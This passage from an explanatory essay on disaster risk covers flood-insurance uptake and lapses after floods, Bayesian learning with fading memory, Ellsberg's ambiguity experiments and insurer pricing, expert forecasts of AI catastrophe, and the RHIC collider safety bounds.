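Gallagher also looked at towns that did not flood but received the same local television news as a flooded area. Flood insurance policies there rose by about 3 per cent, a third as much as in flooded towns, and stayed higher for about six years. Stations carried more than three times as many stories about large floods in years when part of their area had one. A station's area can be very large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles), but viewers far from the water responded as much as those nearby. They also responded just as much whether or not the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own. People weighing the evidence carefully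 would pay more attention to a flood in a similar place, so this result suggests that viewers were reacting to the news coverage rather than to what it implied about their own risk.

### Learning from recent years and forgetting older ones

Someone who uses all the evidence would update an estimate of flood risk by a rule that statisticians call Bayesian updating. In the version that Gallagher tested, the estimated yearly chance of a flood is

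(floods observed + α) / (years observed + α + β)

The two constants, α and β, describe what the person believed at the start. With α = 1 and β = 99, the starting estimate is 1 per cent, and the person holds it as firmly as if it rested on 100 years of records. If the town then records one flood in 100 years, the estimate is still 1 per cent, or 2 divided by 200. A flood the next year raises it to 3 divided by 201, or 1.49 per cent. Each dry year afterwards lowers it slightly, and it takes 99 dry years to bring it back to 1 per cent.

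Gallagher's alternative multiplies the weight of every past year by a number δ (delta) each time another year goes by. If δ is 1, nothing fades and the rule is the same as before. If δ is 0.8, a ten-year-old flood has about a tenth of the weight of a new one, and the whole record counts for only about five years of evidence. With the same starting beliefs and an earlier flood that happened long ago, the two rules give these estimates:

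| Time | Nothing fades (δ = 1) | Older years fade (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the flood | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| Year of the flood | 1.49% | 1.90% |
| After nine dry years | 1.43% | 1.08% |

The person who forgets reacts more strongly and is nearly back to the old estimate nine years later, as the insurance buyers were. Gallagher ran both rules on flood records from 1958 to 2007. The rule that used the full record predicted too small a rise and too slow a decline. Whatever starting beliefs he assumed, the best-fitting version always gave older years less weight.

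The floods Gallagher studied were much more common than the 1 per cent example. The median county had three declared disasters in 18 years, though most would have missed any particular house. His model also describes whole towns, where memory of a flood can fade even if no resident forgets it, because people who remember it move away and newcomers never saw it. When Gallagher assumed that residents count only the years since they arrived, and used the average migration rate of 5.5 per cent a year, he could no longer always reject the version of the model in which memory does not fade.

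The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in towns with growing populations and stayed high in shrinking ones, which have fewer newcomers. But counties where many people moved in did not differ significantly from the rest. His data did not follow individual households, so he could not determine whether the explanation was correct.

### How long people keep a policy

Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, tracked individual policies from 2001 to 2009. The median new policy lasted between two and four years. The table gives the share still in force for policies that began in three different years:

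| Years after purchase | Began in 2001 | Began in 2004 | Began in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 65% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 55% | 48% |
| 4 | 33% | 48% | – |
| 5 | 29% | 38% | – |

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and the total number of policies grew by 14.3 per cent in 2006, compared with 4 per cent at most in the other years. About the same share of the 2006 policies lasted three years as in an average year, which suggests that people who buy in a panic do not lose interest sooner. Short-lived policies seem to be normal in this market, whether or not a disaster prompted the purchase.

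Moving explains only some of the lapses. A flood policy ends when its owner moves, but about a quarter of new policies lapsed within a year, while just under a sixth of Americans in a yearly census survey had changed address in the past year. The survey figure probably overstates moves by policyholders, because it includes renters, who move more often. The median stay in one home was five to six years, much longer than the median policy lasted.

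People who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than people who made none, while those whose claim exceeded 75 per cent of their cover dropped them sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some of these owners had to leave a ruined house and others may have thought another flood unlikely so soon after a bad one. Neither explanation involves forgetting. Owners who thought another flood unlikely would resemble the laboratory participants who took more risks shortly after a large loss.

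### Compulsory purchase

Some people buy flood insurance because the law requires it. Homes in high-risk zones must be insured if they have mortgages from federally regulated lenders. Households in those zones that accept federal disaster aid must also carry insurance for at least three years.

The mortgage rule has often failed to keep homeowners insured. After a 1998 flood in Vermont, officials found that 84 per cent of affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, although the law required 45 per cent of these uninsured owners to have it. According to Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, banks ask for proof of insurance when they grant a mortgage but may not check that the owner renews. This would explain why policies in high-risk zones lasted no longer than policies elsewhere. *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*, published in Resources, however, found that owners in high-risk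 areas kept their insurance longer, and attributed this to both the rule and the greater danger.

The aid rule affects how to interpret Gallagher's result, because a household that insures only to receive aid may drop the policy when the obligation ends. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, Kousky (2017) separated these purchases from voluntary ones in Atlantic and Gulf coast states. She reports in her summary for Resources, *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, that the number of policies rose by a little more than 7 per cent in the year after a hurricane, and that the effect was gone by the third year. Voluntary purchases rose by only 1.5 per cent.

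The aid rule cannot explain the whole rise, because Gallagher's television viewers bought more insurance even though they had no flood and therefore no aid. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) examined places where insurance is voluntary and found a 7 per cent rise that disappeared within five years. The studies differ on how much of the rise is voluntary and whether it lasts three years or nine, but all find that the average rise is temporary.

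After Hurricane Sandy, some New Yorkers bought flood insurance because they had to and others because they had changed their minds about the risk. The storm flooded 87 per cent of buildings in the city's high-risk zone in 2012, and 32 per cent of those within 250 metres outside it. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) compared insurance on the two sides of the zone's boundary. A neighbourhood entirely inside the zone gained an estimated 290 policies in the year after the storm, but lost the gain by the fourth year. A neighbourhood entirely in the strip outside gained about 94, an 85 per cent rise, and still had most of them in 2021.

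Petkov and Ortega argue that people in the outer strip had thought they were safe, learned they were not and bought insurance. In support of this, the policies they bought were cheap ones that they had no duty to buy. People inside the zone may have already known their risk, or been unable to afford their more expensive policies once the obligation ended. The study covers one city and one storm, but forgetting alone would not explain the difference between the two groups, since both should have forgotten Sandy at the same speed.

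### Prices and mortgages

Recent research suggests that people also drop flood insurance, or never buy it, because of its price. A federal pricing reform called Risk Rating 2.0 now bases each premium on the individual property's risk. New customers pay the full price at once, while increases for existing customers are limited to 18 per cent a year. Claims Journal's *Poorer Americans Dropped Federal Flood Insurance When Rates Rose* (2025) reports a study of the reform by Jesse Gourevitch, Max Snyder and Carolyn Kousky, who found that new policies fell by 11 to 39 per cent, depending on the size of the increase. Existing policies fell by 5 to 13 per cent, and people in the poorest areas were the most likely to go without. The programme had 5.7 million policies at its peak in 2009 and fewer than 4.7 million in late 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025), although private insurers have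 made up some of the difference.

Qin and Voorheis (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States*. Using data on individual households, they find that households in floodplains are increasingly protected, but that some low-income homeowners remain uninsured.

Some homeowners may also be uninsured because someone else would bear most of the loss. Phan (2026), in *When the Mortgage Becomes the Backup Plan*, notes that an owner who has paid off little of the mortgage can stop paying after a flood and leave the damaged house to the lender. Outside the high-risk zones, owners who owe the full value of their house are about half as likely to have flood insurance as owners who owe nothing. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, the default rate on uninsured mortgages in the affected areas rose from 9.3 to 11.1 per cent, while the rate on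 insured ones rose by 0.6 percentage points.

Debt helps explain why so few people buy flood insurance in normal times, but not why they buy it after a flood and then drop it. Homeowners who keep paying their mortgages own more of their houses every year, so their reason to keep the policy grows.

### Epidemics

Public health officials often say that governments go through a cycle of "panic and neglect", spending heavily during an epidemic and losing interest when it ends. But some of the changes made after epidemics have lasted. After the respiratory disease SARS spread between continents in 2003, countries adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005, which set out their duties to report outbreaks. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund. These measures still did not make the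 world ready. A committee reviewing the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe one, and COVID-19 arrived less than nine years later.

The budget claim is harder to test. Money for vaccines and hospital care should fall when an epidemic ends, so a drop in total health spending is not evidence of neglect. Researchers would need to track yearly spending on things that are useful before an outbreak, such as laboratories, disease surveillance, stockpiles and trained staff, through several epidemics. Even then, they would lack the comparison that makes the flood studies convincing. Gallagher could compare flooded towns with dry ones in the same year, but COVID-19 reached almost every country at once.

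Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it binds nobody yet. They cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, along with the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed the May 2026 target for the annex and asked for another year, according to a WHO statement published in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target, more than seven years after COVID-19 began to spread.

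Seven years is longer than the rise in flood insurance lasted in most of the American studies, but the delay doesn't show that countries have forgotten. The main dispute is about who benefits. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones fear handing over the data with no guarantee of receiving vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, says that some delegations saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. Countries would probably have argued about this in any year. Fading fear may have made them less willing to compromise, but the negotiating record cannot show whether it did.

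### Kunreuther and Meyer's six biases

In their book *The Ostrich Paradox*, Howard Kunreuther and Robert Meyer blame poor preparation for disasters on six biases. Kunreuther described them at a conference that Contant (2019), in *Why your clients will buy insurance only after a disaster*, reported. Applied to flood insurance, they lead to these predictions:

| Bias | Meaning | Prediction for flood insurance |
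|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Thinking only a year or two ahead | Little spending on flood-proofing, but no clear prediction for a one-year policy |
| Amnesia | Forgetting the lessons of past disasters | Sales fall back after a flood |
| Optimism | Underestimating the chance of a disaster | Low sales in quiet years |
| Inertia | Leaving things as they are | Low sales before a flood, but no clear prediction afterwards |
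| Simplification | Considering only part of the problem, such as the low odds | Low sales even where losses would be large |
| Herding | Doing what friends and neighbours do | Sales spread through social groups |

Optimism, inertia and simplification would each lead few people to insure in normal times, so low sales are not evidence for one over the others. The laboratory bids of zero are ambiguous in the same way. Phan's data are evidence against the strongest form of simplification, because people in areas with higher flood risk do buy more insurance.

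Inertia makes no clear prediction after a purchase, because an owner who does nothing misses the next premium and loses the cover. If policies renewed automatically and many more people then kept them, inertia would be a better explanation for the lapses than forgetting. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose contracts of three, five or ten years attached to the property, which would also reduce lapses. Such contracts would suit homeowners less well if the price were too high, and most already pay 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected losses, according to Gallagher.

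Herding is difficult to separate from learning. Insurance Journal (2024) reports a study finding that after hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, people bought more flood insurance in American counties with closer ties to the flooded areas, as measured by Facebook friendships. They might have been copying their friends, or they might have learned from them how bad a flood can be. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the friends had bought insurance as well as whether they had been flooded. Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up*, found only a modest link between social media posts and insurance, and its direction depended on whether the posts came during or after a flood.

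Amnesia is the only one of the six with a direct test in the flood data, and the results are mixed. The average decline is consistent with amnesia, but migration and the end of the aid obligation could also explain it, and the homeowners just outside New York's flood zone did not forget. Kunreuther's own example of amnesia is a customer who cancels after a few years and says, "God, I've wasted all these premiums". This customer may remember the flood and regret the money, and sales figures can't be used to tell that regret from forgetting.

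### When reacting to a disaster is sound learning

Buying insurance after a flood is reasonable if the flood reveals something new about the risk, and it reveals more when the odds were more uncertain beforehand. In the earlier example, 100 years of records and a firm starting belief kept the increase small. Suppose instead that a homeowner starts with the same estimate of 1 per cent, but with only as much confidence as ten years of evidence would justify (α = 0.1 and β = 9.9). One flood in the first year raises the estimate to 10 per cent. Rushing to buy insurance would then be a sound response to the evidence, as it probably was for many people in the strip outside New York's flood zone.

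Other research suggests that people can update well when the evidence is recent. The economist Lucas Davis found that the full Bayesian rule fitted beliefs about local cancer risk as new cases appeared. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Gallagher notes that those cases all occurred within three years, whereas past floods are spread over decades. People may therefore learn properly from what they have just seen but make poor use of old records, even when a map summarises them. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025) found that Italian house prices fell only after repeated floods, which is a sensible response by buyers if a single flood could be bad luck.

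Sound learning doesn't explain as well why people stop buying insurance. The homeowner with the uncertain starting belief would still put the risk at 5.5 per cent after nine dry years, more than five times the original estimate. Sound learning also doesn't easily explain why sales rise as much after a second flood as after the first, since someone who had learned from the first should learn less from the second. Giving old floods less weight would be correct if the risk were changing, for example because of new flood defences or a warming climate. Gallagher assumed the risk was constant, and cites evidence that most large flood-control projects were complete before his study period began.

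Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 had already shown that pandemics happen several times a century. COVID-19 raised the count from four to five, so a government that had used the full record would have raised its estimate of their frequency by only about a quarter. It had more to learn about how much harm a new virus could do and how well prepared the government was. A few years without a pandemic would add almost nothing to its knowledge of either, so they would not justify a return to the old level of protection.

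## Ellsberg's urns and catastrophes with no known probability

Past influenza pandemics give a government a rough frequency to plan with, but it has no such record for an epidemic of an engineered virus or a disaster caused by an AI system more capable than any yet built. Specialists' estimates of the probability of such events often differ widely. Both are cases of ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when nothing else favours the known ones.

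### Ellsberg's urns

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed rules for rational choice. Anyone who follows them acts as though they had assigned a probability to every event, even one that has never happened, and an observer could work out those probabilities from the person's bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which many sensible people break these rules.

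One of Ellsberg's problems has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A player bets on a colour, draws a ball from one urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches. When the urn is chosen for them, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whether the winning colour is red or black.

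No probability fits both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red acts as though the unknown urn has less than a 50 per cent chance of giving red, and preferring the known urn for black implies the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100 per cent, because every ball is red or black.

Ellsberg's other problem uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player draws one ball, and the four bets pay as follows:

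| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer A to B, and D to C. Choosing A over B implies that red is more likely than black, but choosing D over C implies the opposite, because C and D pay the same on yellow and differ only on red and black. One of Savage's rules, the sure-thing principle, says that an outcome that pays the same in both options should not affect the choice between them. People's choices violated this rule, since the yellow payoff evidently affected them.

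Ellsberg collected these answers informally and gave no counts, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. He also showed people how their choices conflicted with the rules and let them reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the rules, but some others, including Savage himself, kept their original choices.

Ellsberg proposed that people respond both to how likely an event seems and to how much they trust their information. That trust depends on the amount, type and reliability of the evidence and on whether the sources agree. A person may judge red and black equally likely in the unknown urn and still think, "I don't know very much, and I can't rely on that". Seeing two or four balls from that urn, evenly split between the colours, made people only a little more willing to bet on it. Researchers have since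 offered language models similar bets.

### Unlikely losses

Ellsberg's two-urn problem involves an even chance of a gain, whereas a catastrophe is an unlikely loss. The difference matters because people's attitude to unknown odds seems to depend on both the outcome and its likelihood. The economists Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments and found that people tend to avoid unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, and often prefer them for unlikely gains and likely losses.

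Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, tested all four cases in one experiment. Each participant chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mixture and one with an unknown mixture. Participants picked their own colour before they heard what it was for, so nobody could have rigged the unknown bag against them. They could win €20, or lose €20 of the money they received at the start, with a chance of 50 or 10 per cent. The researchers offered a list of known chances to find the one that each person considered as good as the unknown bag. They counted people as neutral if their answer was close to 50 or 10 per cent.

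| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, all participants | Chose the unknown bag, excluding neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% (4 of 26) |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% (11 of 17) |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% (15 of 21) |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% (7 of 25) |

The right-hand column matches the fourfold pattern, but the groups in it are small. For unlikely losses, the two columns show opposite results. Of the 73 participants who faced that bet, 48 counted as neutral, and 39 of those 48 had chosen the unknown bag. Some of them may have mildly liked it, but the list jumped from 7 per cent to 10 and then to 13, which was too coarse to reveal a slight preference. The experiment therefore shows a strong dislike of unknown odds for unlikely losses in only 18 of the 73.

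A 10 per cent chance is also much higher than the chance of most catastrophes. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, used rarer events and larger stakes. They told 99 students that a bag held tickets numbered between 1 and 200, but not how many tickets there were or which numbers were on them. Some students could win €300 if their chosen numbers came up, and others could lose €300 they had received at the start. For each event, the researchers found the known probability that a student treated as equivalent to it.

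Their test needs no assumption about what the students believed. If a student treats the numbers 17 and 80 as each equivalent to a known 1 per cent chance, the student should treat "17 or 80" as equivalent to 2 per cent. On the whole, students gave the combined event less weight than its two parts added together, so they gave each rare event too much weight on its own. The effect was larger for losses. About a third of the students were close to consistent, and the rest overweighted rare events mildly or severely.

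Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, found a related pattern beyond student samples. When the odds are unknown, people distinguish too little between levels of likelihood, so a small chance that nobody can measure may feel much like any other small chance. This resembles probability neglect, but it can occur without a frightening outcome.

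### What insurers charge when the odds are unclear

Insurers face unlikely losses for a living, and surveys show that they ask for more money when the odds are unclear. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, describe three such surveys. In one, 463 actuaries priced various risks, including a warranty that would pay $100 to repair a computer part. In some versions a fault would affect all 100,000 computers at once or none of them. The table converts the actuaries' median answers for that case into dollars:

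| Best estimate of the chance of a fault | Expected loss | Price with a reliable estimate | Price with an ambiguous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $1.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 1 in 10 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Ambiguity raised the median price about tenfold for the rarest fault and ninefold for the next rarest, but only twofold for the most common. Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, but the gaps are large.

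Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, reacted less strongly. They priced cover for a $1 million loss from a leaking underground chemical tank, where the best estimate of the chance of a leak was 1 in 100. They asked for an average of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when experts disagreed. When the size of the loss was also uncertain, they asked for $32,300. The expected loss was $10,000 in every case.

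Reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, also raised their prices. In interviews, some said they would still insure a risk that experts disagreed about, but would tend to refuse at any price if someone might be hiding an important fact. This distinction makes sense because an owner who knows their tank is leaking has the most reason to buy insurance. At the time, few American insurers would cover underground tanks, and several states set up their own funds.

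The prices in these surveys were for hypothetical contracts. Only 40 per cent of actuaries, 19 per cent of underwriters and 9 per cent of reinsurers responded, and those with strong views about unclear risks may have been more likely to reply.

A later survey found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for homes against fire, flood and hurricane, with a possible claim of $100,000. In one scenario, two risk-modelling firms both estimated the yearly chance at 1 per cent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, and in a third, one estimated 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Average one-year premiums were 25 per cent higher for the shared range than for the agreed 1 per cent, and 30 per cent higher for the disagreement.

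Much of that rise can be explained without ambiguity aversion. The midpoint between 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would charge 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found ambiguity aversion, but they calculated the average expected loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250. Median premiums are better evidence of ambiguity aversion because they rose by 50 to 92.5 per cent, more than averaging explains.

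### Judging by the worst plausible probability

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, survey the formal theories economists have built to describe such behaviour. In one of the best known, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, a person considers all the probabilities they cannot rule out, works out each option's expected result at the probability that is worst for that option, and picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

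The rule reproduces the usual choices in both of Ellsberg's problems. In the two-urn problem, a bet on either color from the unknown urn has a worst value of zero, because the urn may contain no balls of that color. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50, so the player prefers the known urn. In the 90-ball urn the worst values are about $33 for bet A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so the player prefers A to B and D to C. The player assumes the worst probability for each bet, not the worst outcome. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between all these bets, because any of them might pay nothing.

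Suppose that a hazard would kill 10 million people, and that experts put its probability anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths then depends on how a government combines the estimates:

| Way of settling on a probability | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Geometric mean of the two ends | about 1 in 31,600 | about 316 |
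| 90% weight on the lowest, 10% on the highest | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1,009 |
| Equal weight on the lowest and highest | about 1 in 2,000 | 5,005 |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

Averaging already leans towards the high end. Of the 5,005 expected deaths in the equal mix, 5,000 come from the possibility that the highest estimate is right. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of the lowest estimate should expect about 100 times as many deaths as that estimate implies. The geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is the square root of their product, is much lower. It may be a good guess at what the experts would say if they pooled their knowledge, but it isn't the expected loss for someone who thinks either estimate could be correct.

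Moving from the equal mix to the worst plausible probability only doubles the expected deaths, but changing the range matters more. If one more expert says 1 in 100 and the government takes that seriously, the worst case rises tenfold to 100,000 expected deaths. The hard part of using the rule is therefore deciding which estimates are plausible, which the rule doesn't specify.

A government that follows the rule also ignores evidence. If 99 experts put the probability at one in a million and one puts it at one in a thousand, the government plans for one in a thousand, just as it would if half the experts had said so.

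The rule can lead to bad decisions when the protective measure carries a risk of its own. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 if nobody does research on a vaccine, and the rest put it far lower. If the research goes ahead, nine experts in ten consider a pandemic almost impossible, but the tenth fears a laboratory leak and says 1 in 900. The average chance is about 1 in 2,000 without the research and 1 in 9,000 with it. The rule still rejects the research because the highest estimate with it, 1 in 900, is slightly worse than the highest without it, 1 in 1,000.

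### Is it a mistake to dislike unknown odds?

The main argument that ambiguity aversion is an error relies on the sure-thing principle. C and D pay the same if yellow comes up, so the player might as well choose between them as if yellow could not come up. C and D then become the same bets as A and B.

Players can also remove the ambiguity in the two-urn problem if they are free to choose the colour. Ellsberg mentions in a footnote that a player could toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. If the unknown urn has 70 red balls and 30 black, the player wins 70 per cent of the time after choosing red and 30 per cent after choosing black, so the overall chance is 50 per cent. Every other mixture gives the same result. Someone who would pay extra to use the known urn could therefore get the same chance from the unknown urn by tossing a coin, without paying extra.

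Inconsistent weights can also cost people money. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that a seller could split one insurance contract into several to exploit people who overweight separate rare events. A customer who sees each of two rare dangers as a 1 per cent risk, but the two together as a 1.5 per cent risk, would pay more for two small policies than for one that covers both.

Ellsberg's argument relies partly on what people choose after reflection. People usually correct an arithmetic mistake when someone points it out, but several of his respondents understood that they had broken the rules and still did not want to change their answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because other experts on the subject reflected and sided with the rules.

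The better defence is that unknown odds usually come with other disadvantages. Whoever filled the urn may have rigged it, and whoever wants to insure a tank may know that it leaks. For an insurer, one mistake about a probability can also affect many policies at once. In the survey by Cabantous and colleagues, the company covered 1,000 homes. At an agreed risk of 1 per cent, it would expect 10 claims a year, give or take about three, if the claims were independent. If the two modelling firms disagreed, it might face an average of 5 claims or of 20. A company that worries about insolvency has good reason to charge more in the second case, even if it doesn't mind ambiguity itself.

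The argument about many policies does not apply to a single event that either happens or does not. Kunreuther and colleagues explain that this makes the actuaries' answers about simultaneous computer faults a direct test. If all the computers fail together, an insurer who believes the best estimate is also the average should charge the same whether or not the estimate is reliable. But an actuary may reasonably think that a disputed estimate of 1 per cent is more likely to be far too low than far too high, because a probability cannot fall below zero. To justify the $11 price by averaging alone, the actuary would have to put the average at about 11 per cent, which requires great doubt about the 1 per cent estimate.

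Coin tosses don't help with catastrophes either, since nobody can toss a coin to choose which side of an epidemic to be on. Real hazards with unknown odds also lack the symmetry of an urn in which red and black are interchangeable. So the urns show that some ambiguity aversion is a mistake, but not that it is a mistake to spend more on a hazard because its odds are unclear. Research is also more useful when the odds are unclear. A study might show that the highest estimate in the 10 million deaths example is impossible, but no study would change the odds of a fair coin.

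### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, gave probabilities for harms that have little or no history. The institute ran the survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a global AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave these probabilities, depending on how fast AI advances by 2030:

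| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Only the 0.08 per cent estimate, about 1 in 1,250, is small in the way that most of the hazards in these cases are. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so that estimate implies at least 640,000 expected deaths. The rapid-progress figure for 2030 implies at least 8 million.

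A government unsure how fast progress will be must also weigh the two scenarios. If it gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is roughly 0.17 per cent, about twice the slow-progress figure. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but the result clearly leans towards the high end, as in the example with 10 million deaths.

Forecasters also disagreed about how society would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill so many people. Experts gave a median probability of 62 per cent to a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

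These medians do not show how far individuals disagreed. In 2024, six forecasters from the group Samotsvety published separate answers to a different question, whether AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. They answered 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. The group combined these into 9.7 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A plain average gives about 17 per cent, and the worst-plausible-probability rule would use 40 per cent if all six forecasters were credible. One forecaster reported wavering between 0.2 and 20 per cent.

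None of these figures comes from a record of past AI catastrophes, and each may also suffer from model error, because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. A government does not always need to settle on one number. If a precaution is worth its cost at 0.08 per cent, it is also worth it at 1 per cent, provided it works equally well at both. The disagreement affects only decisions that would be right at one end of the range and wrong at the other, such as adopting an expensive measure that is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.5 per cent.

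## Collider safety reports and Pascal's mugging: when the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

The forecasts of an AI catastrophe were admittedly rough. Physicists have also had to judge the chance of a disaster with no precedent, but they calculated probabilities of one in a billion or far less. When an estimate is that small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the estimate.

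A particle collider drives two beams of protons or atomic nuclei into each other at almost the speed of light. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei, and some people feared that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them. He wrote that RHIC could not credibly make black holes, but that it might make strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea.

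### Estimating the chance that a collider destroys the Earth

Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the dangers. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which a collision might end the world:

- A black hole forms and swallows the Earth.
- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest-energy state, and the collision tips it into a lower one. The change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
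- A strangelet forms, absorbs nearby atomic nuclei and grows until it has converted the whole planet.

They dismissed the black hole because gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. For the collapse of empty space, they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that were colliding long before anyone built a collider. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough to have affected the Earth by now, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause the collapse.

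Strangelets were harder to rule out. For one to be dangerous, gold collisions would have to be able to make it, and it would have to be stable in bulk, survive long enough while still tiny, and carry a negative charge. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

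Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the lunar argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break apart before it could stop and grow. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Strangelets from those collisions would end up in the gas that forms stars and would destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so each gold collision can have at most a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is at most two in a billion per year.

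Jaffe and colleagues noted that this bound could also fail, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star. They thought this far-fetched and relied mainly on theoretical arguments against strangelets.

### What an upper bound allows

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups had described their results. A bound is the largest risk that the observations permit, and the true risk may be zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would accept a risk of exactly that size. The supernova bound over RHIC's planned ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying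 the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

Dar and colleagues had also concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of two in a billion per year, a run that long would cause one catastrophe on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

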